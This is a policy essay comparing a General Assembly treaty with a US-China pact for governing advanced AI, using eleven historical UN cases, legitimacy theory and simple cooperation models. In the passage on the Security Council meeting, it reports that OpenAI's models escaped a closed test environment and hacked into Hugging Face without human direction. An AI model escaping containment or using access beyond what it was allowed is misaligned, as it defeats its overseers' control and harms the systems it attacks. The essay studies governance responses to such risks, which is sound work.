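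However, the administration does not oppose all government control. It asks developers for voluntary early access to their models. Roytburg reports that it also held up the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and that Trump reminded AI companies of his criminal and regulatory power over them. The administration consistently accepts restraints on American developers from Washington but not from foreigners. A treaty could partly meet this objection by leaving enforcement to national regulators, as most treaties do, but any treaty worth having would still give other countries some say over what those regulators must require.

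The US position could also change. CSIS notes that the first Trump administration endorsed AI principles drawn up by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019 and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The Biden administration then supported the Assembly's first AI resolution and a Council of Europe treaty. A treaty that took several years to negotiate might open for signature under a different president, who would still need the Senate's consent to ratify it.

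### What China supports

China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, repeated this at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026), he put capacity-building at the centre and defined digital sovereignty as each country's right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. This definition is a complaint about American pressure on countries that buy Chinese technology.

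CSIS argues that China uses the UN to reduce the American lead and win influence, especially as Washington withdraws. In the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu criticised "artificially imposed technological barriers", meaning American restrictions on chip exports. Rules that all UN members agreed to might make such restrictions harder to defend, and they probably wouldn't impose new restrictions on China alone. China also has sound reasons to fear AI accidents. In Washington in September 2026, President Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

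China has offered little that would bind its own developers. It signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the Paris declaration, which the United States refused to sign. Neither created a legal duty. China's Global AI Governance Initiative and 2025 action plan set out principles, and the World AI Cooperation Organization that it proposed in Shanghai is mainly about cooperation. China has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres or to cap the size of its training runs. It did not sign the leaders' call, which mentions verification.

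At the Security Council meeting in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. Russia's representative set more explicit limits, saying that each state should decide for itself how humans control AI and that any dialogue must be among governments and proceed by consensus. Russia can therefore sponsor a UN resolution on AI governance, as it did in November, without accepting any outside check.

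American refusal makes China's position easier to hold, because China has not had to show how much it would accept. China hosts test-ban monitoring stations, which suggests that it would accept some monitoring, though not necessarily inspections. The United States could seriously test China's position by offering equal, mutual inspections, but it is not doing so.

### What the developers told the Security Council

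France convened the Council's meeting on AI and international security on 23 September 2026, the day after Trump's speech. The four briefers were Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts models that anyone can download. France had also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Roytburg, but neither briefed the Council, so the only leading laboratories it heard from were American.

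The meeting followed an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its models escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face without human direction. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and singled out Amodei.

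Amodei proposed to the Council that countries cooperate in three areas, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The first was narrow agreements that every country could support, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was systems that let states assess the most capable models and verify each other's commitments. The third was common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify other governments of incidents that affect global security.

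Altman asked for shared standards for measuring what models can do, faster incident reporting and secure channels for warning about vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying the biggest decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". According to Newtalk's *Anthropic執行長：為確保AI安全 必要時將放慢腳步* (2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down when necessary, and Altman said the industry could not refuse to slow down merely because the benefits were large.

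Delangue and Bengio proposed somewhat different approaches. Delangue warned against fear-based accounts of AI and against leaving power with a few companies and countries. He suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their AI agents do, and wanted wider use of open-source tools. Bengio called for licensing of the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Strict licensing could stop developers from publishing the weights of very capable models, and Delangue's company depends on that kind of openness.

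Amodei and Altman went further than their own government, and Amodei's request for verification went further than anything China has offered. Their support does not prove that they would accept a strict treaty. Expensive tests burden smaller competitors most, which is Kratsios's point about entrenching the leaders, and both companies kept building more capable models while they asked for rules. However, Amodei had already angered a president who can hurt his business, so he took a real risk in making his appeal. In June he had also made a fairly specific proposal, described by Ryan (2026) in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, for independent tests of models above a computing threshold, after which a government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

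The industry is also divided. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown. At the launch of the UN Dialogue in 2025, Meta urged other countries to follow the American action plan, according to CSIS.

The ban on AI-made biological weapons is the proposal most likely to get past the veto. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids them to develop such weapons by any method, so the ban would not restrict them further. Its useful part would be a duty on states to stop private people from getting help with such weapons from commercial models. The Security Council imposed a similar duty in 2004, when it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to adopt laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A resolution modelled on it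 could require states to make developers test for biological dangers. But compliance with resolution 1540 has been uneven, and the United States would first have to agree that a safety test is not the sort of constraint Kratsios rejected.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi arrived in Washington on the day of the Council meeting. Two days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both but called the subject AI rather than super intelligence, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026". Neither government is known to have published an outcome from it.

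The two presidents did not announce any limits, tests or inspections, and neither text quoted by ChinaTechNews gives the UN a role. Still, within days of dismissing international control in New York, Washington agreed to discuss AI risks with its main rival. The administration evidently finds direct talks with China more acceptable than rules from a body where each country has one of 193 votes.

Incident reporting is also the item with the widest support. Altman, Amodei, Bengio and the 20 national leaders all asked for some form of it, and the two leading powers have now promised each other a version. The channel will be of little use until they agree on what counts as an incident and how soon a government must report one. It also depends on each government learning what happened inside its own companies. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack itself, but if a developer kept quiet about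 an incident or did not notice it, its government would have nothing to report.

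## What the cases share, and whether legitimacy makes up for absent powers

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks without the other 191 UN members. Whether anyone loses by this depends partly on what the General Assembly has contributed on past problems that a few capable states could cause or solve. The table compares eleven of its efforts.

| Process | Key vote in the Assembly | Did the capable states join? | Duty, and how anyone checks it | Change in conduct |
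|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Approved without a vote | Yes, all of them | No nuclear weapons in orbit; no inspections | Small, since both superpowers had already promised this |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 95 to 4 | Three nuclear powers at the start, China and France in 1992; India, Israel and Pakistan never | No new nuclear-armed states; inspections | Probably large, but disputed |
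| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Adopted without a vote | No | Share the benefits of mining under later rules; no inspections | None visible |
| Driftnet resolutions, 1989 and 1991 | Adopted without a vote | Nothing to join, but all three squid-fishing governments agreed to stop | Stop by a fixed date; patrols | Large in the North Pacific, small in the Indian Ocean |
| Climate convention, 1992, and later agreements | Mandate without a vote | Nearly all, with the United States now leaving | Report emissions; later, targets that each state sets itself | Some, but the size is disputed |
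| Test ban, 1996 | 158 to 3 | Most signed, but nine required ratifications are missing | No nuclear explosions; monitoring stations | Tests almost stopped, partly for other reasons |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | 154 to 3 | Exporters with about half the trade are outside | Assess each export; no inspections | Small |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Mandate by 113 to 35 | No | Give up nuclear weapons; no inspectorate yet | Some investors, no arsenals |
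| Cybercrime convention, 2024 | Mandate by 79 to 60, text without a vote | Not yet in force; the United States has not signed | Outlaw listed crimes and share evidence; weak review | Too early to tell |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2023 | 152 to 4 on the first resolution | Nothing to join | None | None visible |
| AI panel and Dialogue, 2025 | Created without a vote | The United States objects but attended | None | None visible |

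### When capable states joined, and when conduct changed

Assembly votes have been a poor guide to what followed. The Assembly adopted both the Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement without a vote, yet all the leading space powers joined the Outer Space Treaty and none joined the Moon Agreement. The cybercrime mandate passed narrowly and led to a treaty, while resolutions on autonomous weapons passed by much larger majorities and have not led to a treaty.

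Capable states joined when they wrote the main terms themselves, as in 1967, or when the duties were loose, as in the climate convention. They stayed out when other governments wrote a rule that would have made them give up something they valued, such as future mining rights or a nuclear arsenal. This nearly amounts to saying that governments join when it suits them, but the cases also show how joining came to suit them. In 1967 each superpower received the same promise from its rival, and in 1991 Japan protected its access to the American fish market.

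States changed their conduct most on driftnets, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons. Outsiders could detect violations in all three cases, because aircraft can spot nets, seismometers pick up explosions and inspectors can account for nuclear material. At least one powerful state also wanted the others to stop and could penalize them if they continued. Outsiders can measure greenhouse gas emissions too, but no powerful state has punished others for missing their climate targets, and the change in conduct is smaller and more disputed.

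States sometimes joined a treaty without changing their conduct, or complied without joining. Almost every state joined the climate convention, but fossil emissions are about two thirds higher than in the early 1990s. A similar EU rule already bound European arms exporters when they joined the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States and China have not ratified the test ban, yet neither has openly tested since signing it, and Taiwan gave up driftnets at the request of an Assembly in which it had no seat. The number of parties is therefore weak evidence of whether a treaty works.

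### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is the nearest precedent for two rivals agreeing on limits for everyone else. The Soviet Union and the United States submitted the draft together in March 1968 as co-chairmen of a disarmament conference, according to a committee report to the UN General Assembly (1968). States' votes in the Assembly that June did not predict whether they would join. Israel and Pakistan voted in favour, according to the UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), but neither ever joined and both now have nuclear weapons. France abstained but joined 24 years later.

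The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was openly unequal, since it let only five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Argentine critics called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Even so, nearly every state joined. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has built a bomb while under the treaty's inspections.

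Researchers disagree about how much restraint the treaty caused, because a government that never wanted a bomb gives up nothing by promising not to build one. Of 13 statistical studies discussed in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful study, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), matched members with similar non-members, including in their estimated likelihood of joining, and compared their behavior.

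Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. At those rates, about half of non-members and roughly one in nine members would start a programme within a decade. The result depends on the quality of the matching, and a government that secretly wants a bomb hides the evidence researchers would need to match it properly.

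Coe and Vaynman (2015) attribute the success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to collusion between the superpowers, which jointly pressured the countries most likely to break ranks. In their theory, the superpowers could sustain this pressure only because most other states complied voluntarily in return for what the treaty offered them. Joint American and Chinese pressure could hold back a third country on AI, but this would be far easier if most governments already thought the rule being enforced was acceptable.

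Rivalry need not rule out such cooperation. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington foreign policy think tank, points out that the powers reached many of their nuclear agreements during periods of intense distrust.

### A warning about eleven cases, and a review of 224 studies

Eleven cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and they are not a random sample. Most are famous because they succeeded or failed conspicuously, or because they resemble AI in some way. Technical agreements that worked without attracting attention are missing, and so are proposals that were abandoned before the Assembly voted. The possible explanations also overlap. For example, the superpowers wrote the Outer Space Treaty and gave up little by joining it, so it is unclear from this case which of these facts mattered more.

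Larger samples are less encouraging. In 2022 Hoffman and colleagues published in *PNAS* the first systematic review of treaties' measured effects. The team searched 11 databases over ten years, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, according to one of the project's leaders on the Democracy Without Borders website. Only about 82 reported enough detail to be combined, and they covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with a co-author.

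The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so to pool the results the team converted each one into a Z-statistic, which expresses how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. The drawback is that a study with a lot of data can produce a high Z-statistic even if the effect is small.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the findings for policymakers. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their goals, but the team found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, while arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency did not seem to.

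In the review, treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, but those from UN agencies did not. Larger negotiating forums tended to produce weaker results, and the Assembly includes every UN member. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every member except the United States has ratified, had the most harmful results of any treaty reviewed, including increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may receive diplomatic rewards for signing and face few consequences for what they do afterwards.

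These findings do not prove that UN treaties are useless. The UN handles many of the hardest problems, while trade is one of the easier ones because a country can close its market to a partner that breaks a promise. Raising emissions to punish a polluter would harm everybody. The method is also of little use for judging agreements that almost every state joined at once, such as the Paris Agreement. The enforcement result does not show that adding sanctions would make a weak treaty effective, because governments tend to accept sanctions only for rules they already expect to keep.

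Effects were larger when researchers measured them from signing than from ratification or entry into force, which favours the Assembly. Poirier and Hoffman interpret this to mean that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal steps that follow. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they already plan to change.

### The case for asking everyone

An Assembly process might still be worth having if it were the only fair way to make rules. People in every country will live with the effects of advanced AI, but few of their governments have any authority over the companies that build it. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite International Telecommunication Union figures showing that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI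 work. More than 150 countries have none. Camelli and de Mooij conclude that the UN's advantage is "legitimacy through inclusion and universality", though they accept that smaller groups can move faster on technical standards.

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none of them. Seven countries took part in all seven, and no country outside the G7 could have, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers.

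The count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and the Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, in which nearly every government had a say. It therefore measures exclusion from groups outside the UN and does not show whether the 118 governments wanted to join them. Since then, 163 countries have sent delegations to the first Global Dialogue, so the gap in attendance has narrowed considerably, but the gap in influence over AI developers has not.

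Being heard is one basis for legitimacy. Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, proposed another in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990). He argued that rules exert a "compliance pull" of their own when states see them as legitimate, and that this depends on the rules themselves. A rule should be clear enough that states know when they are breaking it, and governments should apply it consistently and adopt it through accepted procedures. On this view, a large vote does not make up for a vague text. The driftnet resolution is clear because it sets a fixed date, while a call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is vague.

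*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) criticises Franck for not separating two meanings of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it has that right. The distinction matters because a majority in the Assembly is at best evidence of what governments believe.

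Buchanan and Keohane then reject several tests of an institution's right to rule. Consent by states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. Consent by democracies counts for more, and Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution without it is illegitimate. But it is not sufficient either, because democracies tend to neglect foreigners and a weak country may have no real choice about joining. Global democracy is out of reach because there is no worldwide public that debates issues together and accepts common decisions.

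By their own standard, a legitimate institution should respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, keep to its own stated rules and purposes, and let outsiders examine its work and challenge its goals. An AI body under the Assembly could do well on openness. But if the leading powers stayed outside, it would struggle to do more good than the alternatives, which would weaken its claim to legitimacy. An American–Chinese pact could do a lot of good and still leave everyone else with no way to challenge it.

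American opposition would not by itself make a General Assembly process illegitimate under this standard. Buchanan and Keohane allow that a few democracies may isolate themselves, and that a democracy waging an unjust war does not discredit an institution by opposing its rules against such wars. The analogy with AI is imperfect because governments have not agreed on a rule that American developers are breaking.

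Other scholars put less weight on inclusion. Lefkowitz's *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. Bernstein's *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (2011) holds that the standards for legitimacy depend partly on which communities have to accept an institution's authority. For a rule on training AI models, those communities would include the developers and their home governments, and a vote by 120 other governments would not show that either accepted it. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* warns that one central body would adapt too slowly, and argues that many overlapping efforts suit a fast-changing technology better.

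### Does legitimacy lead to compliance?

There is little direct evidence on whether states obey a rule because they think its source is legitimate, and that evidence is mixed. The NPT is unequal by design, yet nearly all its members have complied. The children's rights convention has almost universal support, yet the *PNAS* review could not find the benefits it promised. Legitimacy may have helped in both cases, but compliance with the NPT did not depend on it, and it was not enough to secure compliance with the convention.

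Taking part in the negotiations may make governments more willing to accept the result, as seems to have happened with some opponents of the cybercrime mandate. But governments decide whether to attend partly based on whether they expect to be able to accept the text, so those that attend may already have been willing to join.

Evidence about the public is a little better. In *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations?*, Dellmuth (2019) reports survey experiments in four countries showing that reforming an international organisation could strengthen people's trust in it. Climate institutions were an exception, as trust in them depended on people's political beliefs rather than the institution's qualities. If attitudes to an AI body followed the climate pattern, giving every country a vote would win over few people who distrust global governance. Public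 trust also doesn't ensure compliance, since a government may ignore its voters on a technical treaty and companies may resist one that voters like.

The driftnet case suggests a more modest role for legitimacy, since the Assembly's deadline made American trade threats easier to defend. In Coe and Vaynman's account of the NPT, broad acceptance likewise reduces the number of countries that anyone has to coerce, but someone still has to be able and willing to coerce the rest. An Assembly resolution on AI would therefore add most where the United States or China wanted to enforce it.

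### Is one state, one vote fair?

A critic can agree that everyone should have a say but deny that the Assembly gives them one. India and China have more than a third of the world's people but only two of the 193 votes. The 129 least populous members could form a two-thirds majority while representing less than a tenth of humanity, and less than half as many people as the United States and China combined. Some governments that vote in the Assembly have never faced a competitive election, and Taiwan has no vote.

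Real majorities seldom look like that extreme case, because they usually include several large countries. Weighting votes by population also wouldn't help the states that most often complain about being outvoted. Five supporters of the Russian AI draft in November 2026 (Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Iran) have about 3.3 billion people, more than three times as many as the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan combined. With weighted votes, the divided result would have been lopsided in the draft's favor.

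Defenders of equal votes can also argue that the rule protects small countries and isn't meant to measure opinion. Every other weighting would make it easier to ignore Barbados or Estonia. Buchanan and Keohane support this argument, since they think powerful countries threaten weak ones less inside common institutions than outside them. A country with no AI industry has more to fear from a deal two powers make without consulting it than from one negotiated in a common institution.

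The EU's Council combines both principles. Most of its decisions need the support of 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. An AI treaty body could use a similar rule, perhaps also requiring agreement from the states with most of the world's AI computing power. That would bring back something close to a veto for the United States. The leading powers would have to consent to any voting system that could bind them, and they are unlikely to accept one in which others can easily outvote them.

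### When one outsider is enough to spoil the result

How much an absent power matters depends on the problem. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, sorts problems by what it takes to solve them. His *Why Cooperate?* (2007) covers global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped pay for them.

Some of these goods, such as a stable climate, depend on the combined efforts of all states. A country that stays out makes the result worse but does not cancel what the others achieve. Others need only one successful effort. If a single country worked out how to deflect an asteroid, everyone would be safe from it.

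Weakest-link goods depend on whoever does least. A disease can't be eradicated, for example, if one country lets it circulate. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* applies the same reasoning to companies that make DNA to order, warning that suppliers in an unregulated country "can become safe havens" for customers whom others would refuse. Barrett treats mutual restraint as a separate problem, in which states must agree on what not to do, but each would like the others to hold back while it carries on.

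Advanced AI poses problems of all these kinds. One laboratory could find a reliable way to control very capable systems and publish it for everyone. Reporting incidents and protecting children depend on combined effort, so every additional country helps. Keeping a dangerous model's weights off the internet resembles a weakest-link problem, but only among the few actors able to train such a model. An agreement not to build a certain kind of system would need mutual restraint from those same actors.

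Barrett (1999) also explains why voluntary treaties tend to have few committed members, starting from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side pursues its own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Without a world government, countries may be unable to sustain the outcome best for all of them.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this limits a treaty. Suppose each of 100 countries can take a precaution that costs it 10 units and gives every country, including itself, 3 units of safety. If all of them acted, each would gain a net 290 units. But a country acting alone would lose 7 units, so it does nothing.

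Four countries that decide together will act, because each puts in 10 units and receives 12. None of them will leave, because the other three would then receive only 9 each and stop acting, and the country that left would lose its gain of 2. A fifth member would leave, because the other four would continue without it, and it would save 10 units and lose only 3. The treaty therefore settles at four members, which gain 2 units each, while the 96 countries outside it gain 12 each without contributing anything.

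A treaty can escape this trap by changing what countries gain by staying out. Barrett's main example of success is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Prisoners to me, me, me*, a Times Higher Education review of his work, attributes its success to very large health benefits, a modest cost to rich countries, compensation for developing countries, and the parties' ability to impose trade sanctions. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* notes that 24 countries negotiated the protocol and every UN member later ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable sanctions and lost the largest emitter.

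Part of this contrast comes from the problems themselves. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes a distinction between benign problems, on which governments want the same thing, and malign ones, on which their interests diverge. It notes that some scholars consider ozone depletion a benign problem for the European Community. Replacing a few chemicals was also much easier than replacing fossil fuels.

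The incentives to cooperate are more favorable for AI than for climate in one respect. If two countries bear much of the risk from each other's most dangerous systems, each gets a large share of the benefit from the other's restraint, so a group of two may be enough to make restraint worthwhile. But each must be able to tell whether the other is actually showing restraint.

### Two treaties compared

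In a hypothetical example, 120 states sign a treaty on advanced AI and two other states sign a pact. The treaty states together have 8 per cent of the computing power used for the most capable models, the pact states have 90 per cent, and neither agreement covers the remaining 2 per cent. The United States and China actually have about 82 per cent, so the example somewhat overstates the real concentration.

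Suppose first that the aim is to reduce ordinary accidents. Without any rule there would be 100 a year, spread in proportion to computing power. The rule would prevent half of those it covers. The 120-state treaty would prevent 4 accidents and the pact 45. Together they would prevent 49, because neither agreement's effect depends on the other.

Now suppose the aim is to avoid a single disaster that any uncovered developer could cause. Assume that each percentage point of uncovered computing power carries an independent 3 per cent chance of causing it over ten years, and that covered developers never cause it. The chance of avoiding the disaster is then 0.97 raised to the power of the number of uncovered points.

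| Agreement in force | Computing power left uncovered | Accidents prevented a year | Chance of avoiding the disaster for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 5% |
| 120-state treaty | 92% | 4 | 6% |
| Two-state pact | 10% | 45 | 74% |
| Both | 2% | 49 | 94% |

A broad treaty can be nearly useless before the leading powers agree but valuable afterwards. On its own, the 120-state treaty raises the chance of avoiding the disaster by about one percentage point. Once the leading powers have made their pact, the same treaty adds 20 points, because most of the remaining danger then comes from the 120 states.

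The pact also depends on other countries, which the table leaves out. If its two members restricted training, companies would have a reason to move it elsewhere. If a third of the work covered by the pact moved to countries outside it, the uncovered share would rise from 10 to 40 per cent, and the chance of avoiding the disaster would fall from 74 to about 30 per cent. The two powers would then need the countries with spare electricity and money for data centres, such as the Gulf states, to accept the same limits. Those governments would have an unusually good chance to ask for something in return.

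The example assumes, unrealistically, that covered developers obey completely and that every unit of computing power is equally dangerous. A pact that nobody could verify might achieve far less than its 90 per cent. But if only the very largest training runs were dangerous, small developers outside the pact could do little harm for some years, until more efficient methods let them catch up. The two agreements would rank in the same order even if the numbers changed quite a lot, because the 120-state treaty starts with so little of the computing power.

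### When market access would make an outside company comply

The 120 states could try to reach beyond their own 8 per cent by closing their markets to companies that broke the treaty's rules. A company would then weigh the lost sales against the cost of complying. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer based outside these states makes $20 billion in profit on annual sales of $50 billion. If customers in the 120 states account for a fifth of its sales, losing them would cost it $10 billion in revenue and, at the same 40 per cent margin, $4 billion in profit.

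If the treaty required safety tests before release that cost the company $1 billion a year, including delays, the company would comply, because that is less than the $4 billion at stake. To enforce a rule, members generally need to account for a larger share of the company's profits than compliance would take up. Here the tests would take up 5 per cent of profits, so even countries with a tenth of the company's market could enforce them. This helps to explain why companies often adapt products worldwide to the rules of a large market such as the EU.

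But if the company halted training while its rivals continued, customers would move to better models, and its profits might fall from $20 billion to $4 billion. Complying would cost it $16 billion, or 80 per cent of its profits, so the members would need to make up more than 80 per cent of its market for stopping to be worthwhile. A group of countries without the United States or China would be unlikely to reach that share, because each company would keep its home market and whatever it sold to its own government.

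Each company would lose less by stopping if all its rivals stopped too, since none could then take the others' customers. Each might lose a quarter of its profits, and the threat of losing access to a much smaller market could be enough to make it stop. But the rivals would all stop together only if the governments with authority over them agreed, and the market threat was supposed to make that agreement unnecessary.

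Enforcement at the border also works better for products than for training. Regulators can test a model that a company wants to sell in their country, but not one that stays in the company's laboratory. The company could sell an older, approved model abroad while training a more dangerous one at home. Its government might pay it to continue the training, and then lost sales would matter little.

Product rules have gaps too. A company can sell a tested version to members and an untested one elsewhere, so the rules protect members' customers but do nothing about a model that could cause harm across borders. Members cannot easily keep out models whose weights anyone can download. The threat to close a market must also be believable, and a country whose hospitals and banks rely on one developer's model may be unwilling to give it up. Competing models, including the Chinese open ones, make the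 threat easier to carry out.

The Montreal Protocol's parties included the main producers of the chemicals it controlled, so a country outside it risked losing its suppliers as well as its customers. Under an AI treaty without the leading powers, the main producers would be the outsiders, and parties that restricted trade with them would cut themselves off from the best models. The United States could also retaliate, and a treaty that cost its AI companies billions in sales would probably provoke a stronger response than the threats it made over the plan to cut shipping emissions.
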